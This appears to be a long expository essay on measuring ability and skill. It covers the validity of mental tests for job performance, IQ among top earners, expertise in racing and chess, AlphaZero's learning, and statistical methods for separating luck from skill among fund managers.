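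### Predicting performance at work

Job performance is a better check on mental tests than scores on other tests, because each job has its own skills and the employer, not the psychologist, decides what counts as success. In a 1998 summary of 85 years of research on hiring methods, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Psychologists quoted this figure for more than twenty years.

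In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cut the 0.51 estimate by two-fifths in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They traced the figure to 515 studies by the US Employment Service, from which Hunter had used the jobs of medium complexity. The average correlation observed in those studies was 0.28, which two corrections had nearly doubled.

The first correction allows for errors in the ratings. Most studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often rate the same worker differently. Hunter assumed that their ratings would correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36, an estimate of how well the test would predict a perfectly reliable rating. Sackett and colleagues accept this step.

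They reject the second correction, which was for range restriction. Hunter estimated that workers' test scores were only 67% as spread out as applicants' scores, and correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51. But he had no data on applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers pooled from many jobs. People who apply to be accountants are more alike than the entire workforce, so this method probably overstated the restriction.

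The way the studies were run also gives reason to doubt his figure. About 80% of them tested people who already had the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores. Since nobody was hired on the test, hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only through some other method that favoured high scorers. Sackett and colleagues found that common hiring methods rarely correlate with each other above 0.5. If a firm hires the best 30% of applicants by a method that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the people it hires still have 90% of the applicants' spread in test scores. The spread would fall to 67% only if the firm hired extremely selectively by a method almost identical to the test. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the spread was 94%.

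European figures had the same problem. One analysis of 120 studies raised the observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, using estimates of range restriction from only 20 of the studies, although 78% of the 120 had tested existing staff. Sackett and colleagues kept only the correction for unreliable ratings, which gives 0.40. They averaged this with the results of a British analysis and the two American sets to get their overall estimate of 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now rank above ability tests.

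*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the decision to leave studies of existing staff uncorrected. There is a reasonable case for some correction, because firms often combine several hiring methods and the people they hire by mistake tend to leave before researchers test them. Other critics object that the new average mixes simple jobs with complex ones, where ability may matter more. Sackett and colleagues admit that 0.31 may be slightly too low, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. In the most severe indirect restriction they find plausible, a firm hires only the top 5% by a method that correlates at 0.5 with the test. Correcting for that would raise 0.31 to about 0.35. Returning to 0.51 would require much better evidence about applicants than anyone has produced.

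The table shows what the old and new estimates of the correlation mean for two particular people, assuming that test scores and performance both follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Share of variation in performance explained | Chance that the higher scorer performs better, two people picked at random | The same chance if their IQs differ by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 68% |
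| 0.51 | 26% | 67% | 80% |

On the new estimate, even when two workers' IQs are very far apart, the lower scorer has almost a one-in-three chance of being the better worker. The test is more useful to an employer who hires many people, because the errors in predicting each person's performance mostly cancel out. If a firm hired the top-scoring tenth of a large pool of applicants, their average performance would be about half a standard deviation above the pool's average.

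General ability predicts success in training well, with a correlation of about 0.5, and Hambrick and colleagues conclude from research on jobs that it continues to predict performance even after long experience. Classical theories of skill imply that it should matter less by then, because people rely on it while learning a task and practised routines then take over. The positive correlation across hundreds of occupations is good evidence of a general ability, since no single set of job skills could explain it. But each study compares workers with others in the same job, so the results can't be used to rank an excellent nurse above an excellent electrician.

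### Ability among top earners

Earnings might allow that comparison because they put people in different occupations on one scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish records to compare 59,000 men's scores on a compulsory test taken before military service with their average wages over eleven years in mid-career. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

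The occupational results were similar. In Linköping University's (2023) summary, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest that family resources and luck explain who gets to the very top.

Ordinary luck would not produce a plateau. In the additive model, if ability and luck both follow bell curves, average ability rises in a straight line with the result. More luck makes the line less steep, but higher earners are still more able on average. The line flattens at the top only if luck compounds. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. The most able people gain little from this because they would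 have succeeded anyway. Moderately able people are far more numerous, and the lucky ones among them fill most of the top places.

It is a plausible mechanism, but the plateau may be peculiar to the Swedish data. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged in its announcement that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, then ran the same analysis on Finnish conscripts and found that the curve had no plateau and got steeper towards the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test score at about the 60th percentile. The average score was at the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and at the 80th for the top 1%.

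Terviö had more than 3,000 men in each percentile of earnings, while the Swedish sample has about 600. His wage data were cruder at the top because the statistics office had replaced every wage in the top 1% with the group's median, but this should have made the curve flatter, not steeper. He could not explain the difference between the countries. High earners may be able to report more of their income as capital gains in one country than in the other, or future high earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. He called both ideas speculative.

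Terviö and two colleagues later added Norway, with records for more than 350,000 men in each country, and found nearly the same shape there as in Finland. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints their abstract and connects it with a claim that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. The data support a weaker claim, because the top 1% in Finland and Norway scored on average one standard deviation above median earners, about the difference between an IQ of 100 and 115. The Swedish plateau is at a similar height. The countries therefore differ much more in the slope near the top than in how able their top earners are.

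Men who earn similar amounts also vary a lot in their scores. In the Finnish data, a quarter of the men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored at least as well as the typical man at the 98th. Almost none of the top earners in Finland and Norway had very low scores, but some men with high scores earned very little. A very high income is therefore decent evidence that a man's ability is not low, but weak evidence that he is more able than someone who earns half as much. A low income is even weaker evidence of a particular man's ability.

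### The racetrack study

In 1986 Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker published a study that seemed to show a kind of complex thinking with no link to IQ. They recruited 30 men who had gone to the races regularly for years. The men first studied the published facts about the horses in ten real races and predicted which horse in each race would be the favourite when betting closed. Ceci and Liker classed the 14 men who did this very well as experts and the other 16 as non-experts. The experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the non-experts 99.3.

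The men then judged 50 invented races in which Ceci and Liker varied the facts about an unnamed horse. The researchers used the answers to work out how each man combined the information. The experts let one fact change the importance of another, rather than simply adding up good and bad points. For example, a slow time might count for little if the horse had been forced wide on a bend. Their judgements fitted a model with up to seven interacting variables. The complexity of a man's reasoning had no clear relation to his IQ. *A Day at the Races* stresses in its abstract that regular racegoers reason in this way despite some low IQ scores.

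Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry objected in 1988 that the sample was tiny and the measures unreliable. They also recalculated the correlations within each group. IQ correlated with the number of favourites a man had identified at 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the non-experts. After a correction for unreliability, the correlations were 0.59 and −0.42.

The objection about sample size is stronger. With 14 men, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so it is compatible with no relation or a very strong one. Correcting for unreliability makes the estimate larger but not more certain. The gap in average IQ is no more informative, since the experts' true advantage could be anywhere from about −10 to +13 points. Hunt (2011), in *What Use Is Intelligence?*, uses the study as an example of research that can detect only large relationships. If the true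 correlation were 0.3, about the same as for job performance, a study of 30 people would fail to detect it nearly two-thirds of the time.

Ceci and Liker stood by their conclusion in a reply subtitled "When the Critics Go Fishing", in which they accused the critics of searching for a correlation that suited them. The accusation has some merit, because anyone who splits 30 men into two groups and can choose among several measures of success has a good chance of finding a correlation of 0.35 somewhere. But such a small sample can't rule out a link either, so the accusation doesn't support Ceci and Liker's own conclusion. Hunt (1995) remarked that some writers who had dismissed IQ in the 1980s later recanted, and cited a 1994 publication that Ceci had co-written.

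Despite these objections, the study supports a more modest claim, that an IQ score does not strictly limit how well someone can think in a domain they have studied for years. A few clear cases of men with below-average IQs reasoning in a complex way about horses are enough to show this, and Ceci and Liker found some. Their measure of expertise was narrow, though. The favourite is the horse that attracts the most money, so the experts were good at predicting other gamblers' bets. Ceci and Liker did not show that the experts won more often or made a profit.

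Larger studies of other skills suggest that general ability and domain skill both contribute. Hambrick and colleagues describe an experiment in which pianists played music they had never seen before. Past practice explained 45% of the variation in how well they played, and working memory another 7.4%. In a study of 155 students who played poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the variation in skill, and working memory added about 7%. In both studies, working memory helped experienced and inexperienced performers about equally, which fits the additive model.

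Even then, the result can depend on how researchers measure success. In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, those with better fluid reasoning chose somewhat better moves in positions that the researchers set, with a correlation of 0.27. But among players of the same general level, fluid reasoning was not significantly related to rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the set positions were new to everyone, whereas in a real game a skilled player can steer towards familiar ones. If so, general ability matters most when players can't rely on what they already know.

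In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn later reported that the kind of knowledge a racetrack expert has does not carry over to an unfamiliar situation until somebody points out the similarities. A man may be able to weigh seven facts about a horse and still not realise that he could weigh seven facts about a company in the same way.

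## Chess masters and chess programs outside chess

Chess skill is much easier to study than skill at predicting racetrack favourites, because chess players have Elo ratings. Ceci and Liker had to invent their own measure because nobody keeps an official record of who predicts favourites well. Psychologists have tested chess players since at least 1927, when three researchers compared eight grandmasters with people who didn't play and found no difference in general intelligence or visual memory.

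### What chess masters know

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. According to the mathematics blog Math with Bad Drawings (2013), strong players easily memorised a position from a real game but did as badly as novices when the pieces stood in an arrangement that could never arise in play. A better general memory would have helped with both boards, so the advantage must come from experience of similar positions.

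Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, in long-term memory. A chunk usually contains three or four pieces, according to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025). Someone who can hold six items in mind can therefore remember six separate pieces or six chunks totalling about 20 pieces. A scrambled board contains few chunks, so an expert has to remember single pieces like everybody else.

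Reingold et al. (2001) cite an estimate that an expert knows 50,000 to 100,000 chunks. Later researchers added templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Players link these patterns with typical moves, so a grandmaster immediately sees a few promising moves and may consider only about 100 positions in several minutes. Masters also calculate further ahead than weaker players when a position requires it, and Campitelli and Fernand Gobet once recorded a grandmaster looking 20 moves ahead for each side.

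Much of this skill seems to help only with chess. Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) gave experts and novices two visual search tasks with the same chess pieces, and the experts did better only on the task that required them to recognise something specific to chess. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) cites a review by Eliot Hearst and John Knott, who concluded that chess masters' general memory is no better than the average person's. Their conclusion goes further than the memory experiment, which shows only that general memory can't explain the experts' advantage on real positions.

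### Cognitive ability among chess players

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues claimed in 2007 that IQ and expert performance are uncorrelated in fields such as chess. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues tested this in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016) by combining 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation was 0.24, so cognitive ability explained about 6% of the variation in chess skill. Of two players picked at random, the one with the higher cognitive ability score will be the better player about 58% of the time.

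The figure is an average over four broad abilities, each of which had a correlation with chess skill between 0.22 and 0.25. Short-term memory was one of them, which is some evidence against Hearst and Knott's conclusion. Tests with numbers predicted chess skill best, at 0.35, while visual and spatial tests correlated at only 0.13, although chess looks like a visual game. Full IQ tests had a correlation of just 0.10, but that estimate rests on six results. One of these was −0.51, from a small group of elite young players, and without it the average rises to 0.24.

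The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 in samples with an average age under 18 and 0.11 in adult samples. It was also 0.32 among players without an official rating and 0.14 among those with one. Ericsson's theory predicts this pattern, because he thought experts acquire mental routines that gradually replace general ability. Research on experienced workers suggests the opposite. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because a chess player can rely on stored patterns while a pianist sight-reading new music cannot.

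The studies can't show whether age or skill causes the difference, because all the adults had ratings and most of the young players didn't. The researchers also used ratings to measure the skill of rated players, but almost always used a chess test for the others. Differences in practice complicate the comparison further, since by adulthood they have had years to affect ratings. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, players who started by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later.

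Range restriction may explain the rest. Ratings in the rated samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, while the Elo system assumes 200. The standard correction for this difference raises the correlation only from 0.14 to about 0.19. But 200 may be too low if the relevant population is everyone who plays chess, since beginners are rated below 800 and experts above 2000. With a standard deviation of about 350, the corrected correlation would be 0.32, the same as for unrated players. Nobody knows the right standard deviation, so the weak correlation among rated adults is poor evidence that general ability stops mattering at the top.

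The studies also leave out people who never took up chess. *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined seven studies that compared players with non-players. The players scored higher by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, or about 7 IQ points. A random player would outscore a random non-player about 64% of the time.

Sala and colleagues also tested Ericsson's suggestion that scientists and other experts score well on intelligence tests because universities use similar tests to decide whom to train. Chess clubs don't set entrance exams, yet their members score above average. Education doesn't seem to explain this either, since the difference was 0.38 in the six of seven studies that matched the groups on education. So Ericsson's argument fails for chess, though the total sample was only 485 people, and some of those counted as players were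 children who had signed up for a school course.

To find out whether chess caused any of this difference, researchers have to teach it to people who would not otherwise have learned it.

### Teaching chess to schoolchildren

A 2016 review by Sala and Gobet found that children who took chess lessons improved their test results by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. The gain was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. If the lessons caused these gains, this would be an impressive case of far transfer.

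Almost all the studies compared chess pupils with children who continued with normal lessons. That comparison mixes the effect of chess with the effect of getting something new. A new activity can be exciting, its instructors may be unusually keen, and teachers may expect more of the children who take part. An active control group is given a different new activity, such as checkers, so that both groups get something new.

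*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes two experiments of this kind in Italian schools. In the first, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of checkers and 98 had only their normal lessons. All took a six-problem mathematics test before and after. After Sala and Gobet adjusted for age and earlier scores, the average scores were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for normal lessons, differences that could have been due to chance.

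The second experiment randomly assigned three classes to chess, the board game Go or normal lessons. This time, 15 hours of games replaced some of the children's mathematics and science lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60. With only 52 children and one class per activity, a good or bad teacher could have produced these differences.

The first experiment was also small. If chess really raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations more than checkers did, a comparison of groups this size would miss the effect roughly half the time. Better evidence comes from an English trial by John Jerrim and colleagues, in which 1,965 children had a year of chess lessons and 1,900 didn't. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group,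 but that matters less when the result is zero, because novelty would normally make chess look better than it is.

The trial is fairly convincing evidence that 25 to 30 hours of chess do not produce a lasting improvement in school results. It can't rule out a short-lived gain or an effect from the thousands of hours a master puts in. Researchers can't randomly assign children to become grandmasters, so they have instead asked grandmasters to play unfamiliar games.

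### Two games that require reasoning backward

In the centipede game, two players take turns to decide whether to stop the game and split a pile of money or pass and let it grow. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used these amounts:

| Decision | Who decides | First player's money if the game stops | Second player's money if the game stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
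| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Game theorists solve it by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. At decision 6, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so a player who cares only about money will stop. That would leave the first player with $32, so the first player should stop at decision 5 and take $64. The same reasoning applies at every earlier decision, so the first player should stop immediately and take $4, although both would earn far more if they kept passing for a while.

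In a well-known 1992 experiment, only about 5% of people stopped at once. But when Palacios-Huerta and Volij gave the game to highly ranked chess players in *Field Centipedes* (2009), 69% stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. They concluded that backward induction is second nature to expert chess players. If so, this would be a remarkable case of a chess skill carrying over to a decision about money.

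Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with players at two American tournaments in 2008. The result was almost the opposite. Only 3.9% of 102 games ended at the first decision, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first ended the game there. Of the players who reached the last decision, 37% passed, giving up $64 so that an anonymous opponent would get $256.

These players may have been unable to reason backward. To check, Levitt and colleagues had the same pairs play Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever makes the total exactly 100 wins $10 and the other player gets nothing, so trust and generosity don't matter. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must leave the total between 91 and 99. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on down to 10. The second player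 can always make the total 10, and so can always win.

In 57% of the games, one player took control at 10 and made no mistake afterwards, so many chess players could reason backward, or at least notice that round numbers mattered. Levitt and colleagues then changed the range to 1 to 10. This made the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and the first player could win by starting with 1. Only 13% of games went this way, and in nearly two-thirds nobody took lasting control until the total was 78 or higher. Another team had found that 14% of its players solved a related but shorter game on the first move. Even grandmasters were only slightly better than the other chess players.

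Fifteen people played both versions of the race perfectly. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. So passing is poor evidence that someone can't reason backward.

The best decision in the centipede game depends on what the other player will do. Suppose that the first player plans to pass once and then stop. If the opponent stops at decision 2, the first player gets $2 instead of the $4 from stopping immediately, but if the opponent passes, the first player can take $16. Passing therefore earns more on average if the opponent's chance of passing is above one in seven. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, about nine in ten opponents passed, and first players who passed earned an average of $44.85, so stopping for $4 would have been a mistake for a player who wanted to make money.

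Different expectations could therefore produce both results. If players at one tournament expect almost everyone to stop, they should stop too, while equally clever players who expect some cooperation should pass. The opponent mattered greatly in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's own laboratory experiment, where students who played against chess players reached the backward-induction outcome ten times as often as students who played against each other.

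It is harder to explain why the two groups of chess players expected different things. Levitt and colleagues mention that tournament players often cooperate, for instance by agreeing to a draw or sharing prize money. One grandmaster said of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." But Palacios-Huerta and Volij's subjects were chess players too, so this custom can't explain the difference unless it was much weaker among them. Levitt and colleagues' players also faced the same partner in three games, but they didn't know this in advance, and stopping at once was just as rare when the centipede game came first. Because the conflict remains unexplained, the 69% result is weak evidence of transfer, particularly since Race to 100 is a cleaner test and gave much less impressive results.

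### Guessing what other people will guess

Björn Frank and Christoph Bühren tried a game with many more players. Each person picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone worked that out and picked 33, the best guess would be 22. Repeating the argument leads down to 0, the only number that everyone can choose without anyone wanting to change.

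Zero is a bad guess in practice because most people stop after a step or two of reasoning. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* gives the preliminary results of an online round with over 6,000 chess players. The average guess was 32.2, so the winning number was 21.5. The 28 grandmasters averaged 33.0, slightly further from the target than the overall average. Players rated 200 points higher guessed only about one point lower on average. The winning number was only 12.6 in an earlier contest among *Financial Times* readers, though they had more time to think.

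A grandmaster might see that 0 is the theoretical solution and still avoid it because he expects other people to miss it. That would be sensible, but the ideal guess was about 21, not 33. In a second round, people competed only against others with similar ratings, so a grandmaster no longer had to allow for amateurs. Bühren and Frank (2010), in *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares*, report that grandmasters still acted much like other people, and conclude that chess players' skills are specific to chess.

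The prize was only a voucher, and a grandmaster competing against thousands of others had little reason to think hard. Even so, the result fits chunking theory. A grandmaster has stored tens of thousands of patterns of chess pieces, but none helps to predict what strangers will write in an online form.

### Tasks that share components with chess

Campitelli and colleagues think that researchers have often looked for transfer in the wrong places. They start from Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's 1901 theory that learning carries over from one task to another only when the two have elements in common. Chess has few elements in common with mathematics and even fewer with reading. In 2025 Campitelli and colleagues proposed that chess players should have a large advantage on tasks that involve the same mental steps as chess.

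They chose the Tower of London task and the cognitive reflection test. In the Tower of London task, people move balls between three pegs to reach a target arrangement and have to plan the whole sequence first, much as a chess player does. The cognitive reflection test consists of three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to answer 10. A chess player similarly has to resist the first move that comes to mind and check whether there is a better one.

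The study compared 25 strong players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. The players solved 98% of the planning problems and the students 72%. On the reflection test, the players scored 69% and the students 25%. These differences amount to 1.23 and 1.54 standard deviations, far above the average difference of 0.49 between chess players and non-players. Sala and colleagues had already included these data in that average, so they are not additional evidence for it.

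Campitelli and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show that chess caused the advantage. People who like to plan and check their answers may be more likely to take up chess. The players may also have tried harder because they were paid, while the students received course credits. Other researchers found a smaller advantage of 0.72 on the planning task with weaker players, and only 0.25 when they limited the time for planning.

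The theory can also explain any result if researchers identify the shared components only after seeing the data. For example, Race to 100 seems to share a component with chess, because both require a player to think several moves ahead, yet most chess players failed to solve the harder version. This may be because chess players search forward from familiar positions, while Race to 100 requires them to reason backward from the end, but that explanation relies on knowing the result. Researchers could test the theory better by listing the components of many tasks in advance, predicting the size of the chess players' advantage on each, and then teaching chess to beginners to see whether the predicted gains appear.

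### AlphaZero and the difference between learning and playing

A conventional chess engine, like Deep Blue, can play only chess. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). DeepMind gave the program the rules of each game but no examples of human play. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these numbers to look ahead and choose a move. The program played a very large number of games against itself, and training adjusted the network to match the moves selected by the search and the results of the games. AlphaZero beat a leading program in each game.

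DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games: chess, shogi and Go. Each network started from random play, so nothing AlphaZero had learned about chess made learning Go any faster. The chess network could not play Go at all, because its inputs described a chessboard and its outputs were chess moves.

AlphaZero was therefore a fairly general learner but not a general player. A general player already does well in many domains, whereas a general learner can become good in many domains with enough training in each. The trained chess network is about as narrow as Deep Blue, but the learning method succeeded in three domains without its designers having to supply the strategy for any of them. An evaluator has to say whether a score belongs to the trained network or to the learning method.

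AlphaZero could learn only two-player games that had fixed rules and no hidden information, and that it could play millions of times. A fund manager can't train this way, because she can't replay last year's stock market against a copy of herself.

The same distinction applies to people. Most of the experiments with unfamiliar games tested chess masters as players, because each master got only one attempt. Levitt and colleagues point out that their results measure how people respond to a new problem, not how well they would learn it with practice. They did see some learning, since pairs who had already played the easier version of Race to 100 took control of the harder one by the time the total reached 12 in nearly 30% of games, about twice as often as pairs who hadn't. A grandmaster who does badly on the first attempt might still improve faster than other people, and that would be better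 evidence of general ability than the first score.

A person who learns Go after chess can also still play chess, and can use the same language, arithmetic and study habits for both. AlphaZero learned each game from scratch and needed tens of millions of games of chess to master it. Carlsen had played about a thousand serious games by the age of 19. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because he had also played many casual games and studied other people's. AlphaZero became the stronger player, but on Chollet's measure, which counts how much experience a learner needs, Carlsen learned much more efficiently.

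## Fund managers and AI trading agents

Investment success is weak evidence of ability, for two reasons. A chess player can play a hundred rated games in a year under the same rules, while a fund manager gets one annual return, much of which depends on what the whole market did. Share prices also already reflect what everyone else knows, so a manager has to be better informed than the other traders.

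Researchers separate a fund's performance from the market's by calculating alpha, the return beyond what exposure to known market risks explains. Suppose the market earns 10% more than cash in a year, and a fund has a beta of 1.2, meaning it usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. Exposure alone should earn the fund 12% more than cash, so if it earns 13% more, its alpha is 1%. Most studies also allow for a fund's exposure to small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. The alpha they measure is still a mixture of skill and luck.

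### How far luck can go

Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill and each has a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that a particular manager beats it ten years running is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of the 1,000 will do it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%.

A perfect decade is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 managers are skilled and have a 60% chance of winning each year. A skilled manager is then about six times as likely as an unskilled one to win ten years in a row. But there are 99 times as many unskilled managers, so a manager with a perfect record has about a 94% chance of being unskilled.

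The size of the returns says more than the number of winning years. Take a manager with a true alpha of 2% a year and a residual volatility of 6%, which is the standard deviation of the part of her yearly return that market exposure doesn't explain. Over T years, luck shifts her average by a typical amount of 6%/√T, called the standard error. The t-statistic is the measured alpha divided by its standard error, and researchers usually start to take an alpha seriously when it reaches 2. Her expected t-statistic is

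$$t = \frac{2}{6/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{3}$$

which reaches 2 after 36 years. After ten years it is only about 1.05. An extra 2% a year for 36 years would double an investor's final wealth, so this is a valuable skill that almost nobody could confirm within a career.

After 36 years, half of all managers with this much skill would still fall short of 2, and an 80% chance of reaching it takes about 73 years. About 23 of 1,000 managers with no skill would exceed 2 by luck. Using daily returns instead of yearly ones doesn't help, because the error in an average return depends on how many years the record covers. Making more independent bets would help. If they halved the manager's residual volatility without changing her alpha, she would need nine years instead of 36.

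### Testing thousands of funds at once

One manager's record is too short, but researchers can ask whether a whole industry contains more good records than luck would produce. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, did this for US funds with a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial histories by drawing at random from real data. It works as follows:

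1. Estimate each fund's alpha and market exposures from its monthly returns.
2. Subtract the alpha from the fund's return in every month. The fund now has an alpha of exactly zero, but its ups and downs remain.
3. Draw months at random to make an artificial history as long as the real one. October 1987 might appear twice or not at all. Every fund gets the same months, because funds that own similar shares tend to be lucky together.
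4. Estimate every fund's alpha again in the artificial history and record the t-statistics.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the artificial t-statistics with the real ones.

Any alpha in an artificial history is luck. If the real industry has more very high t-statistics than the artificial histories do, some managers have skill. If it has more very low t-statistics, some managers do worse than bad luck can explain.

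A set of lecture notes, *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, explains the logic with two imaginary managers, one who earns exactly 5% in every period and one who loses exactly 5%. Subtracting each manager's average return leaves zero in every period, so both have an alpha of zero in every artificial history. Luck therefore can't explain the gap between their actual returns. With thousands of real funds, the method can show that some managers are skilled without identifying them.

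After costs, the funds performed poorly. In one of the study's comparisons, luck alone would put the best 5% of funds above a t-statistic of 1.88, but the actual figure was 1.51. The worst 5% were below −2.85, compared with −1.86 expected from luck. Fama and French conclude that few funds earn enough to cover their costs. When they added back the funds' annual charges, they found evidence of both superior and inferior managers at the extremes. Some managers do seem to choose shares better than chance, but their investors rarely benefit.

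The notes also estimate how much of the spread in the funds' t-statistics comes from skill. The standard deviation was 1.18 in the artificial histories and 1.32 in reality. Since the variances of independent effects add, true skill has a standard deviation of about 0.6 and accounts for about 20% of the variance. If we pick two funds at random, the one with the better t-statistic is truly better about 65% of the time, which is roughly how often a mental test picks the better of two workers.

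The average fund does badly because, as Fama and French point out, all actively managed US share funds together hold something close to the whole market. As a group they can therefore earn only about the market's return minus their costs. Like an Elo rating, alpha compares people with their rivals. If every fund manager became much better at analysing companies, the average alpha would hardly change, so an alpha of zero doesn't show that a manager lacks ability.

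### Tests that miss skill and tests that invent it

Four years before Fama and French, Robert Kosowski and colleagues used a similar bootstrap and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied 1,788 US funds from 1975 to 2002 and calculated that luck alone should give nine of them an alpha of 10% a year over five years, but 29 achieved it.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, investigated why the two teams disagreed. They took real fund returns, set the alphas to zero and gave a known share of the funds a positive alpha. In their main case, 5% of the funds got an alpha of 0.75 times their residual volatility, or 4.5% a year for a fund with a volatility of 6%. With five years of data, Fama and French's test detected that some funds were skilled at most 15% of the time. The test allowed false alarms up to 10% of the time, so it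 was hardly better than guessing.

Funds with short histories were part of the problem. Because the test draws months from the whole period, a fund that existed for 23 months may have only 11 months in an artificial history. Samples that small often produce very high t-statistics by chance, so the test overestimates the effect of luck and skilled funds no longer stand out. When Harvey and Liu used only funds with complete five-year records, the detection rate rose to 22%. It reached 66% in the most favourable case they tried, where a tenth of the funds had an alpha as large as their volatility.

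Kosowski's team had the opposite problem. They resampled each fund separately, which Harvey and Liu found produced too many false alarms. In an industry with no skill, the test should have detected skill 5% of the time, but it did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on which part of the results it used. With a corrected method, the evidence for skill falls between that of the two earlier studies.

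Fama and French's results are therefore weak evidence that skilled managers are rare. But skilled managers are still hard to identify, even with the corrected tests. In Harvey and Liu's simulations with complete records, the highest alpha among unskilled funds was on average higher than the highest among skilled funds, because there were so many more unskilled funds.

The same difficulty affects attempts to count skilled managers. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* estimates that 75.4% of US share funds between 1975 and 2006 had an alpha of zero after expenses, meaning their managers picked shares just well enough to cover their costs. In later simulations, this kind of method wrongly put 65% of funds with a true alpha of 2% or −2% in the zero group. Many of the 75.4% may therefore have had a positive or negative alpha.

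### Skill measured in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, object to using alpha to measure skill. *Active Managers Are Skilled* explains that investors put more money into a fund if they believe it will earn them a positive alpha. A large sum is harder to invest well than a small one, so the alpha falls as the fund grows, and investors stop adding money only when it reaches zero. If investors recognise skill, even excellent managers should therefore earn them an alpha of about zero.

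Berk and van Binsbergen instead measure skill by value added, which is the alpha before fees multiplied by the money under management. A manager who earns an alpha of 10% on $10 million adds $1 million a year, while one who earns 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million. They found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and that large differences between funds lasted up to ten years. Better funds also collected more in fees, and managers' current pay predicted their future performance.

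According to CXO Advisory's summary, the average fund added $270,000 in value a month between 1977 and 2011, but the median fund lost $20,000 in value a month. A minority of large and successful funds pulled up the average.

The argument about inflows is persuasive, and it shows why ranking managers by percentage return can be unfair to those who run large funds. But multiplying returns by fund size doesn't remove luck. A $10 billion fund with a residual volatility of 6% typically swings by $600 million a year from luck alone, six times the value added in the example, so the ten-year persistence matters more than any single year's figure.

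Size also depends on context. A fund may be large because its parent company has a famous name or a good sales force, or because the manager inherited it from a successful predecessor. The measure is good evidence that some combinations of manager and firm can beat the market, but it doesn't separate the manager's contribution from the firm's.

### IQ and trading results in Finland

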